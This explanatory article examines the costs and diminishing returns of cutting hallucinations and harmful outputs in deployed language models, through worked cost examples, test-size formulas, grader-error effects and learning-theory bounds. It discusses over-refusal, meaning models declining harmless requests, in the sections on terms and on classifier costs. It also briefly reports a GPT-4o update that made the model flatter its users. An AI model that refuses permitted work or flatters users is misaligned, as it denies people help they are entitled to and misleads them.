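# The cost and diminishing returns of reducing hallucinations and harmful outputs in deployed language models

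## Errors, harmful outputs and what "diminishing returns" means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The models sometimes state false things, and sometimes give answers that hurt the user or help the user hurt someone else. Developers work on both problems before they release a model and for as long as people use it.

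Reducing errors and harmful outputs takes money, staff time and computing power. It can also make a model less useful, because a more cautious model answers fewer questions. In economics, returns diminish when each additional unit of spending brings a smaller result than the last. For language models, that result could be the number of errors removed, the proportion removed or the benefit to users, and returns can diminish by one measure while holding steady by another.

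### The basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its claimed source. In one case documented in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system cited a nonexistent policy of reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Such statements look no different from correct ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

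Researchers often distinguish statements that contradict facts about the world from statements that contradict a text in the model's input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second kind with a summary that says the American drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the news article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a web search can supply a missing fact but does not stop a model from misreporting the page it retrieved.

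A harmful output is a response that gives dangerous help, or that hurts or misleads the user, as judged against a stated policy. Suppose a user writes in a rage about a friend, and the chatbot encourages the anger and urges the user to end the friendship that night. The answer may contain no factual errors. Whether it counts as harmful depends on the policy, so two developers can grade the same answer differently. They are much less likely to disagree about whether a stated birthday is correct. Some answers, such as false medical advice, are both factually wrong and harmful.

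Abstention means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, as the model should have done with Kalai's birthday. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, also counts responses withheld because they would conflict with human values, though "refusal" is a clearer term for those. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions the model attempts to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model is useless, so an error rate means little without the coverage.

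Over-refusal, the matching problem for harmful outputs, occurs when a model declines a harmless request. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because the request contains the word "kill". *Blind Refusal* (2026) traces the problem to safety training, which also teaches models to decline harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. It argues that the usual tests define over-refusal too narrowly because they count only plainly safe requests. Refusing to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule may also be wrong, even though the person is asking for help with breaking a rule.

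### The life of a deployed model

To build a language model, developers and data workers first collect text from across the internet, then clean and filter it. The developer then trains the model on this text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This general training, called pre-training, produces a base model that has learned a broad range of language and information.

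Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the responses with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine the model's behaviour. Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, which artificially generated training examples have begun to reduce.

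To release a model, the developer builds it into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. OpenAI runs each candidate model through test datasets, has experienced staff talk to it, checks it for safety and then tries it on a small number of users. Until spring 2025, the company used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It then committed to treating hallucination and other behavioural faults as possible reasons to withhold a release.

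After release, the developer monitors usage and complaints and issues updates. An update may add post-training or connect the system to a database of recent facts, and neither requires repeating pre-training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately.

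Developers eventually replace a deployed model with a new one. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default in ChatGPT. Mint reported in *ChatGPT becomes smarter, less verbose and better at remembering you* that subscribers to two paid plans could keep using the older model for three months before OpenAI retired it. Developers can use what they learn from one model to test its successors. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*, OpenAI tested the new model partly on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Developers choose challenging prompts like these because models fail on them, so the scores do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

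### Where developers can reduce errors

Developers can start reducing errors and harmful outputs by cleaning the training data. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and they can take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. But Kalai and colleagues argue that, for statistical reasons, pre-training would lead a model to generate errors even if every sentence in its training data were true.

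In post-training, developers can reward answers that a checker has verified, train the model specifically to be more factual, or teach it to abstain when it is uncertain. They can also train it to decline dangerous requests, but this risks making it refuse harmless ones too.

Other measures work when the model answers a question. With retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model replies, without changing the model itself. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* gives the examples of a state's current governor and the price of petrol, which a model would otherwise take from outdated training data. With reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which helps with problems that it can break into parts but takes more computing power.

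Finally, a developer can add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Developers usually combine several of these measures. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth, which places safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that if one fails, the others limit the damage.

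These measures differ in when the developer pays for them. A round of post-training is largely a fixed cost spread over every answer the model gives, so an expensive round can still cost little per answer. Search, reasoning and classifiers add a cost each time they are used, which means that even a cheap check can become expensive in a popular product. At a million answers a day, a check that costs a tenth of a cent per answer comes to $1,000 a day.

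Hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks, and no combination of methods makes them reliable enough for critical uses. When OpenAI described the improvements in its newest models in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (September 2026), it still gave factuality its own heading.

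### Why the work does not end at release

Several things keep developers at work on a model that has already passed its tests:

- Facts change after the developer has collected the training data, so an answer that was right at release can become wrong without any change in the model.
- Users bring new requests, as OpenAI found when people began to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.
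- Rare failures appear only at scale: among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave for ChatGPT in 2025, a fault that affects one user in a million each week would reach 500 people a week.
- Updates can undo earlier gains, and OpenAI withdrew one in April 2025 after a set of changes that had each looked beneficial together made GPT-4o flatter its users.
- Tests stop discriminating between better and worse models, because they become outdated or because the questions find their way into training data.

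Some of this spending is maintenance. A developer who refreshes a database of facts or repairs a fault introduced by an update may end the year with the same error rate as before. Comparing the year's spending with the improvement in that rate would suggest that the money achieved nothing, even though the rate would have risen without it.

### Three senses of diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns" can have three senses. In the most literal, each further unit of spending removes fewer errors than the last. In the second, returns diminish only if the same spending cuts errors by a smaller proportion, say by a third where it once cut them by half. In the third, returns diminish if each error removed is worth less to users than the errors removed before it.

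An example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, 10% of them contain a factual error, and each halving of this rate costs the developer $1 million.

| Change in error rate | Daily errors removed | Daily errors left | Cost per daily error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 | $20 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 25,000 | 25,000 | $40 |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 12,500 | 12,500 | $80 |

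The cost per error avoided doubles at every step, but the developer has not become less effective, since each million dollars still halves the remaining errors. In general, if the system gives *N* answers a day, a share *p* of them is wrong, and halving the error rate costs *C*, the halving removes *Np*/2 daily errors at a cost of 2*C*/(*Np*) each. The cost per error is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate.

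The number of errors removed therefore falls almost as a matter of arithmetic. The second million dollars would have to eliminate every remaining error to match the 50,000 removed in the first step. If a developer reports that each improvement now prevents fewer wrong answers, that does not show that the technology is reaching a limit.

The finding would be different if each halving cost more than the last. If the second halving cost $2 million and the third $4 million, the cost per daily error removed would rise from $20 to $80 to $320, quadrupling at each step. Half as many errors left to remove would account for one doubling in each step, and harder work would account for the other.

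If use of the chatbot doubles to two million answers a day while the developer cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, users still receive 50,000 wrong answers a day. But the halving now prevents 50,000 errors instead of 25,000, and the cost per error avoided stays at $20. Growth in use can make the next improvement worth paying for even when its cost has not fallen.

Engineers' rules of thumb disagree about whether an equal cost per halving is realistic. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who spent about five years at the carmaker Tesla, describes a "march of nines", from 90% reliability to 99% to 99.9%, in an interview that the forum user ctoth shared as *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He says that "Every single nine is a constant amount of work." Each nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, which is a little more than three halvings. On his account, the same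 work always removes 90% of the remaining failures, but that is a tenth as many failures each time. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running reliable online services, describes a much steeper rise, in which one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. That cost includes redundant equipment and the time of engineers who could have built new features instead. Both rules come from practical experience, not from measurements of hallucinations or harmful outputs in language models.

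The value of removing an error does not necessarily follow either curve. Google observes that people whose smartphones work only 99% of the time will not notice if a service improves from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who mistypes questions and skims the replies may not notice when the error rate drops from 1.25% to 0.6%. This halving would then be worth less than the earlier ones, even if it took no more effort.

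Later reductions in errors can also be worth more than earlier ones. Most people would laugh at advice to put glue on a pizza, an example mentioned in Communications of the ACM, but a false court citation in a lawyer's brief is harder to spot and more damaging. If developers fix the absurd errors early, the remaining ones may be the most damaging. Similarly, a firm that has an employee check every answer saves little as errors become somewhat rarer, until they are rare enough for the firm to stop checking. The improvement that makes this possible may be worth more than all the previous ones together.

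## How the marginal cost of an improvement is measured

The marginal cost of an improvement is the extra cost of one further reduction in errors. A developer can calculate it by comparing two versions of a system and dividing the change in cost by the change in error rate:

marginal cost = Δ*C* / Δ*e*

Here Δ*C* is the additional cost of the new version, and Δ*e* is the fall in the error rate in percentage points. If a developer spends $10 million and the share of responses with a factual error falls from 8% to 6%, the improvement costs $5 million per percentage point.

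The marginal cost of an improvement is the added cost divided by the reduction in the error rate, and both are hard to measure. The cost may consist of money, waiting time or answers that users no longer get, which have no common unit. The error rate comes from a test, and testing becomes more expensive as errors become rarer.

### Units of cost

For training compute, the developer divides the price of the extra training by the fall in the error rate, as in the $10 million example. The cost per error avoided also depends on how many answers the model gives while it is in use. At a million answers a day, a fall of 2 percentage points prevents 20,000 wrong answers daily. Each avoided error costs about $1.40 if the model stays in use for a year, and about $5.50 if it stays in use for three months. This calculation leaves out the cost of abandoned experiments. It also attributes the full cost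 of the training to factual accuracy, although the same training may have improved the model's coding or tone.

For expert labour, the marginal cost is the total spent (hours worked times hourly pay, or statements checked times the price per check), again divided by the fall in the error rate. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators judge each of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers, at about $7.50 per claim. At that price, 10,000 judgements for use in post-training would cost $75,000. A developer would also have to buy some of the judgements again, because the answers to 46% of the questions in that study can change over time.

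Other costs recur with every answer. A model that reasons for longer or reads search results costs more to run because it processes more tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The marginal cost of avoiding one error is the extra cost per answer divided by the fall in the error rate. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of how hard it is to verify false articles written by language models, prices a web search at 2.5 cents. At that price, if one search per answer removes a fifth of all errors, each avoided error costs $1.25 when 10% of answers were wrong before and $12.50 when 1% were.

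Delay can be measured the same way, in seconds instead of cents. If each answer takes five seconds longer, users wait about four minutes in total per avoided error at the higher error rate and about 42 minutes at the lower one. The developer's accounts don't include this time. These figures are averages across all questions, including easy ones that gain nothing from the extra work.

When users can choose how long a model reasons, the product has several error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, and covers two ChatGPT models released that August. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most use is at those settings.

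Reducing harmful outputs may lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. The marginal cost can then be measured as the number of additional harmless requests refused for each harmful output prevented. For example, a chatbot might receive a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. If a safeguard classifier blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and mistakenly blocks 0.1% of the others, it refuses about 1,000 harmless requests, or 11 for each harmful output prevented. If 1,000 of the requests were dangerous, the same classifier would refuse only about one harmless request for each harmful output prevented. To calculate the marginal cost, a developer therefore needs to know how common dangerous requests are as well as the classifier's two error rates. The ratio also gives equal weight to a crude answer and one that helps someone build a weapon.

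### Lost coverage

A model can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. The clearest published example uses SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader sorts each reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping incorrect answers to a minimum. On OpenAI's website in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared an older model, o4-mini, with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini:

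| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model had slightly higher accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model's coverage was 51 percentage points lower and its error rate 49 points lower, so it lost about one point of coverage for each point of error reduction. But most of the missing answers would have been wrong. The share of correct answers fell by only 2 points, or about 0.04 correct answers lost for each error avoided. Lost correct answers are usually a better measure of what users gave up than lost coverage, because a user loses little when a model withholds a false statement.

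Comparing two models mixes up what they know with how cautious they are. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rerunning o4-mini and a newer model with and without an instruction never to abstain. With the instruction, the newer model answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% wrongly, almost the same as o4-mini. Without it, the newer model answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its lower error rate therefore came almost entirely from abstaining, which lost it about one correct answer for every ten errors avoided.

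Removing the remaining errors by abstention alone would have lost many more correct answers per error avoided. The model could have declined every question, losing 16.0 points of correct answers to avoid 20.8 points of errors, or almost eight correct answers for every ten errors. It had already withheld the answers most likely to be wrong, so the remaining answers were more likely to be correct. Measured in correct answers lost, returns diminish even in proportion to the errors left.

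The same article tests a simple remedy on four leading models. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do not, it abstains. The article gives scores from which the shares of wrong answers follow by subtraction:

| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% to 9% | 71% to 61% | 0.5 |
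| GPT-5 | 44% to 14% | 49% to 42% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 47% to 15% | 49% to 36% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% to 20% | 37% to 34% | 0.3 |

The remedy needs three calls to the model instead of one. Counting all calls equally, GPT-5 needed about 7 extra calls per error avoided, Gemini 3 Pro about 11 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 20. Claude Opus 4.5 lost fewer answers per error avoided than Gemini 3 Pro but needed about twice as many extra calls, so which of the two benefits more from the remedy depends on whether the developer is more limited by lost answers or by extra calls.

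### Putting a price on an error

To compare lost answers with avoided errors, a developer has to decide how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this in the question. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The threshold *t* sets the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the 2026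 article both give 3.

Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, these penalties give the following scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 of the credit for a correct answer. From *t* = 0.5 upwards, both models score below zero, and a model that declined every question would score exactly zero. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since nobody had told the models about any penalty.

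The threshold *t* determines how many correct answers avoiding one error is worth. A remedy that loses one correct answer for every two errors it avoids is worthwhile at *t* = 0.75, where avoiding an error is worth three correct answers, but makes the system worse at *t* = 0.25, where it is worth only a third of one. Two developers with identical measurements but different thresholds can therefore disagree about whether the same change is an improvement.

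Some researchers use a different scale for the same rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer at a threshold of 0.85 earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. The model's best decision is unchanged, but the scores are much smaller in magnitude, so they can't be compared across papers without checking the scale.

Models do not yet follow stated thresholds well. The four leading models in the 2026 article abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the two-answer check all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models and found that all 12 would have done better at *t* = 0.75 by never answering. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place,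 raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording rather than the penalty for an error, so a measured loss of coverage can reflect how the tester phrased the prompt.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, the model judges in a separate chat whether its own answer is correct, and the system withholds answers whose estimated probability of being correct falls below *t*. Someone must first correct those estimates using answers that people or graders have marked. When Moon corrected them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at *t* = 0.75 than giving the models the option of answering "I abstain". Controlling coverage this way brings back a labour cost, because the marked answers have to be for questions like those that users ask.

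No test can determine the right value of *t*. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. The later discussion of the value of fewer errors covers what users lose when they check an answer or act on a wrong one.

### Rare errors need larger tests

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has cut the error rate by a fifth. Chance alone will make two test results differ, so the test must be large enough to tell a real improvement from luck. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates, the number of responses needed from each version is approximately:

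*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk. For a 20% relative reduction, the formula gives the numbers in the middle column:

| Old error rate | Responses per version, different prompts | Prompts if both versions answer the same ones and the update adds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3,200 | about 390 |
| 1% | about 35,000 | about 3,900 |
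| 0.1% | about 350,000 | about 39,000 |

Each tenfold fall in the error rate requires a test roughly ten times larger, because almost all of the test's information comes from failures, which become rarer as the system improves.

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the size of test needed, because some of the random variation cancels out. Kalai and colleagues used this pairing in their 2026 experiment to gain statistical power. The last column shows the best case, in which the update corrects a fifth of the errors and introduces none. Real updates usually break some correct answers, so they need a larger test. Even in the best case, the test must be ten times larger whenever the error rate falls tenfold.

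A test can miss a large change in a model's failure rate. In OpenAI's August 2026 system card, the share of acceptable responses to difficult prompts about extremism was 94.3% for the previous ChatGPT model and 90.6% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured failure rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 5.7% to 9.4%. OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference, which may mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to show the change. By the formula above, a test with 80% power to detect a change of this size needs about 800 separate prompts per version.

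A test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*. After 300 responses with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer would need to test about three million responses and find none. The limit applies to deployed use only if the test prompts resemble real requests.

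### Counting the errors

OpenAI reports two factual error rates, the share of claims that contain an error and the share of responses that contain at least one. An improvement can reduce the two by different proportions. The answers that Niwa and colleagues checked contained 11.3 claims on average. If each claim in an answer of that length has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 70% of responses contain an error. Halving the claim error rate to 5% lowers the response error rate to 44%, a relative reduction of only 37%. The difference is smaller at lower rates, where cutting the claim error rate from 1% to 0.5% almost halves the response error rate.

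A developer can also lower the response error rate by shortening the model's answers, because shorter answers contain fewer claims. Other tests favour long answers. OpenAI's health tests, for example, award points for useful content, and extra text gives a model more chances to earn them, so OpenAI subtracts points from responses longer than 2,000 characters.

Human fact-checking is the most expensive way to count errors. Niwa and colleagues spent about $85 per response, at $7.50 per claim and 11.3 claims per response. When two more annotators rechecked 50 of the claims using the passages the first group had relied on, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. But the annotators could not settle 29% of the original claims from the permitted sources. A developer's choice to exclude such claims or count them as unsupported can change the error rate more than an update does.

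Using language models as graders makes large tests affordable. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, in which a model splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one with web searches. OpenAI now uses a grading model with web access to measure its models' factual error rates. Recent costs depend mostly on whether the grader searches the web. *VEX-Bench* reports that automated fact-checking costs over 20 cents for articles that cost about 0.1 cents to write. Searches account for about two-thirds of fact-checking costs on average. *MUCH* (2025), a set of claims labelled for hallucinations, required about 13,000 requests to OpenAI models, which cost roughly $50, or 0.4 cents per request.

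The difference in price between human and automated checking determines which tests a developer can afford. To detect a 20% reduction in the error rate, from 1% to 0.8%, a developer needs about 70,000 responses from the two versions combined. Checking them would cost almost $6 million with human reviewers at $85 per response, or about $14,000 with an automated fact-checker at 20 cents per response. If the error rate starts at 0.1%, the automated cost rises to $140,000, which covers only testing whether the update worked.

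Testing a model costs money even when the answers are already known. The 2026 SimpleQA experiment cost $2,778.56, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the models' reasoning about the questions. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life so that he did not have to look up the facts, but few questions that matter to users have an expert so readily available.

Tools can also make human checkers faster. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, with model calls costing $3.20 per paper. Reviewers working alone took 95.6 minutes per paper and found 5.6 of the known problems. With the system, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. Checking a paper differs from checking a chatbot's answer, but having people work with such a tool may suit answers that are too important to leave to an automated grader.

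### When the grader is wrong

Automatic graders make mistakes, and how often depends on the task. On short questions with a known answer, Moon found that the main grading model matched human labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that looked for the expected words.

Open-ended answers are harder to check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked an automatic fact-checker's verdicts against the same kind of web evidence. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A developer who trusted the checker could therefore spend money fixing answers that had no errors.

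False alarms distort the measured error rate more as a model improves. Suppose a grader catches 90% of faulty responses and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. When 10% of responses are faulty, it flags 10.8%, which is close to the true rate. When 1% are faulty, it flags 2.9%, and most of the flagged responses are good. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only to 2.4%, a relative reduction of about 15% instead of 50%.

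This can make returns appear to diminish when they don't. With the same grader, a halving of the error rate from 10% to 5% would appear as a fall of about 41%. A developer who kept halving the error rate at a constant cost per halving would see the reported improvements shrink because of the grader's errors, and might wrongly conclude that the method had stopped working.

People can remove most of the false alarms by checking only the responses that the grader flags. In a test of 35,000 responses with a 1% error rate, the grader in this example would flag about 1,000. If each contained one suspicious claim, checking those claims by hand at $7.50 each would cost about $7,600, far less than checking all 35,000 responses. These checks would not find the 10% of faulty responses that the grader missed, so someone must also check a sample of the responses that passed.

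A grading model's high agreement with people can also be misleading. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that three annotators endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of a grading model's verdicts, but treats this as only a limited check because almost all their labels were the same. If 1% of responses are faulty, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human checker 99% of the time and finds no errors. A developer needs to know how the grader performs on the faulty responses, and measuring that takes many examples of them.

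### Why tests wear out

A test becomes saturated when models do so well on it that too few failures remain to separate a good model from a slightly better one. OpenAI's Standard evaluations, which test for harmful outputs, had become "relatively saturated", so the company introduced Production Benchmarks, which use difficult conversations based on real use of its products. It built them around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses.

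Testing on hard prompts is cheaper because detecting an improvement takes fewer responses. If a model fails on 10% of the selected prompts but only 0.1% of ordinary ones, detecting a 20% reduction in failures takes about 3,200 responses per version instead of 350,000. But scores on hard prompts do not reflect ordinary use, so nobody outside the company could convert a reported fall from 10% to 8% into the number of harmful answers avoided per day, which is needed to calculate the marginal cost.

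Building a test from old failures can also make a new model look better than it is. If two models each fail on 1% of ordinary prompts, but on different ones, a test built from the older model's failures will show the older model failing every question and the newer one hardly any, though users would notice no improvement. The real sets are less extreme because they draw on the failures of several models, but a gain on old failures is still likely to overstate the gain in everyday use. Tests can also show a decline that doesn't appear in real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI measured a statistically significant regression in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The company said it would investigate the discrepancy.

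Replacing a test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders, datasets and methods change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. The same model may have a failure rate of 2% on an old test and 10% on its replacement. OpenAI therefore runs a few earlier models on the current test and publishes their scores alongside the new ones, which gives a fair comparison across several months of releases. Finding out whether an improvement costs more today than it did three years ago would require running the older models on the same prompts with the same grader, and knowing what the developer spent in between.

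## Theoretical reasons why the remaining errors cost more to remove

Theory can indicate which errors should be cheap to remove and which expensive, even when a developer's spending isn't public. For factual errors, the main results come from learning theory, which studies what a model can infer from its training data, and information theory, which studies how much a model of limited size can store. For harmful outputs, the closest guide is an older theory about how testing improves ordinary software.

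### Why true training text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues explain why even entirely true training text leads to errors by comparing two tasks: generating a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is at least as hard as judging, because a model that generates only valid statements has in effect already told them apart from the invalid ones. The proof uses the language model itself as the judge:

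1. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text contains only valid statements. The model gives every statement a probability, and its generation error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.
2. Test the judge on a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from the same source as the training text and half of them errors picked at random.
3. Let the judge accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise.
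4. Compare the judge's error rate on this test with the model's generation error rate.

The comparison gives a lower limit:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

If the judge wrongly accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates the error at least that often. The judge can also fail by rejecting a valid statement. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of probability, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

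If there are 364 possible errors for every valid statement and the judge is wrong on 10% of the test, a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) generates errors at least 19.7% of the time. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling it.

The link to classification matters for cost because researchers already know why classifiers fail. Some fail because the model is too simple for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model could not tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind" in sentences beginning "She lost it and was" and "He lost it and was", so it was wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding words corrects every sentence of this kind at once.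 Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, and the developer has to remove these errors one fact at a time. As models improve, they should therefore eliminate errors about patterned facts in bulk, and a growing share of the remaining errors should concern arbitrary facts, which take more work to correct.

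### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the judge's error rate with something that a developer could count. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. If *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples *N*, then with at least 99% probability:

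generation error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, and a calibrated model errs at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the second of these terms grows to 12 points, and the lower bound on the error rate falls to about 8%.

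Singletons indicate how much the training data leaves out. The chance that the next example will be new is roughly the share of past examples that occurred exactly once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people the text never mentioned. A calibrated model answers those questions as readily as the others, and its guesses about these people are wrong 364 times out of 365.

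Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient learning method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about *s*, so no proof under the same assumptions could establish a much higher minimum error rate.

Several of the assumptions probably make the error rate lower than it would be in practice, because real training text contains mistakes and people can state the same fact in many ways. Other assumptions make the result harder to apply. Real facts often contain clues, as when a name suggests a nationality, and the mix of questions users ask differs from the mix the training text answers. An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, requires true statements to be sparse and every unseen statement to be about equally likely to be true (*Innovation*, 2026).

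Calibration is the assumption that matters most for deployed systems. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, and the formula implies that a model without errors would have to be badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A developer can go below the floor by training the model to abstain, but the model then answers fewer questions. Lowering the floor itself requires training text that repeats the rare facts.

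### An illustration of the long tail

How much text or memory that would take depends on how unevenly users spread their questions. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose users ask about a billion facts, and their questions follow Zipf's law, under which the second most popular fact attracts half as many questions as the first, the third a third as many, and so on. If the model memorises the *m* most popular facts out of *M*, it covers a share of the questions equal to:

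(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) ≈ (ln *m* + 0.58) / (ln *M* + 0.58)

For a billion facts the denominator is 21.3. Multiplying *m* by ten adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator, so each tenfold increase in memorised facts covers about 11 more percentage points of questions:

| Facts memorised | Questions covered | Extra facts per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% | |
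| 10 million | 78% | 0.8 million |
| 100 million | 89% | 8 million |
| 1 billion | 100% | 83 million |

Each halving of the share of uncovered questions takes more new facts than the last. Cutting it from 40% to 20% takes about 14 million more facts, from 20% to 10% about 105 million more, and from 10% to 5% about 226 million more.

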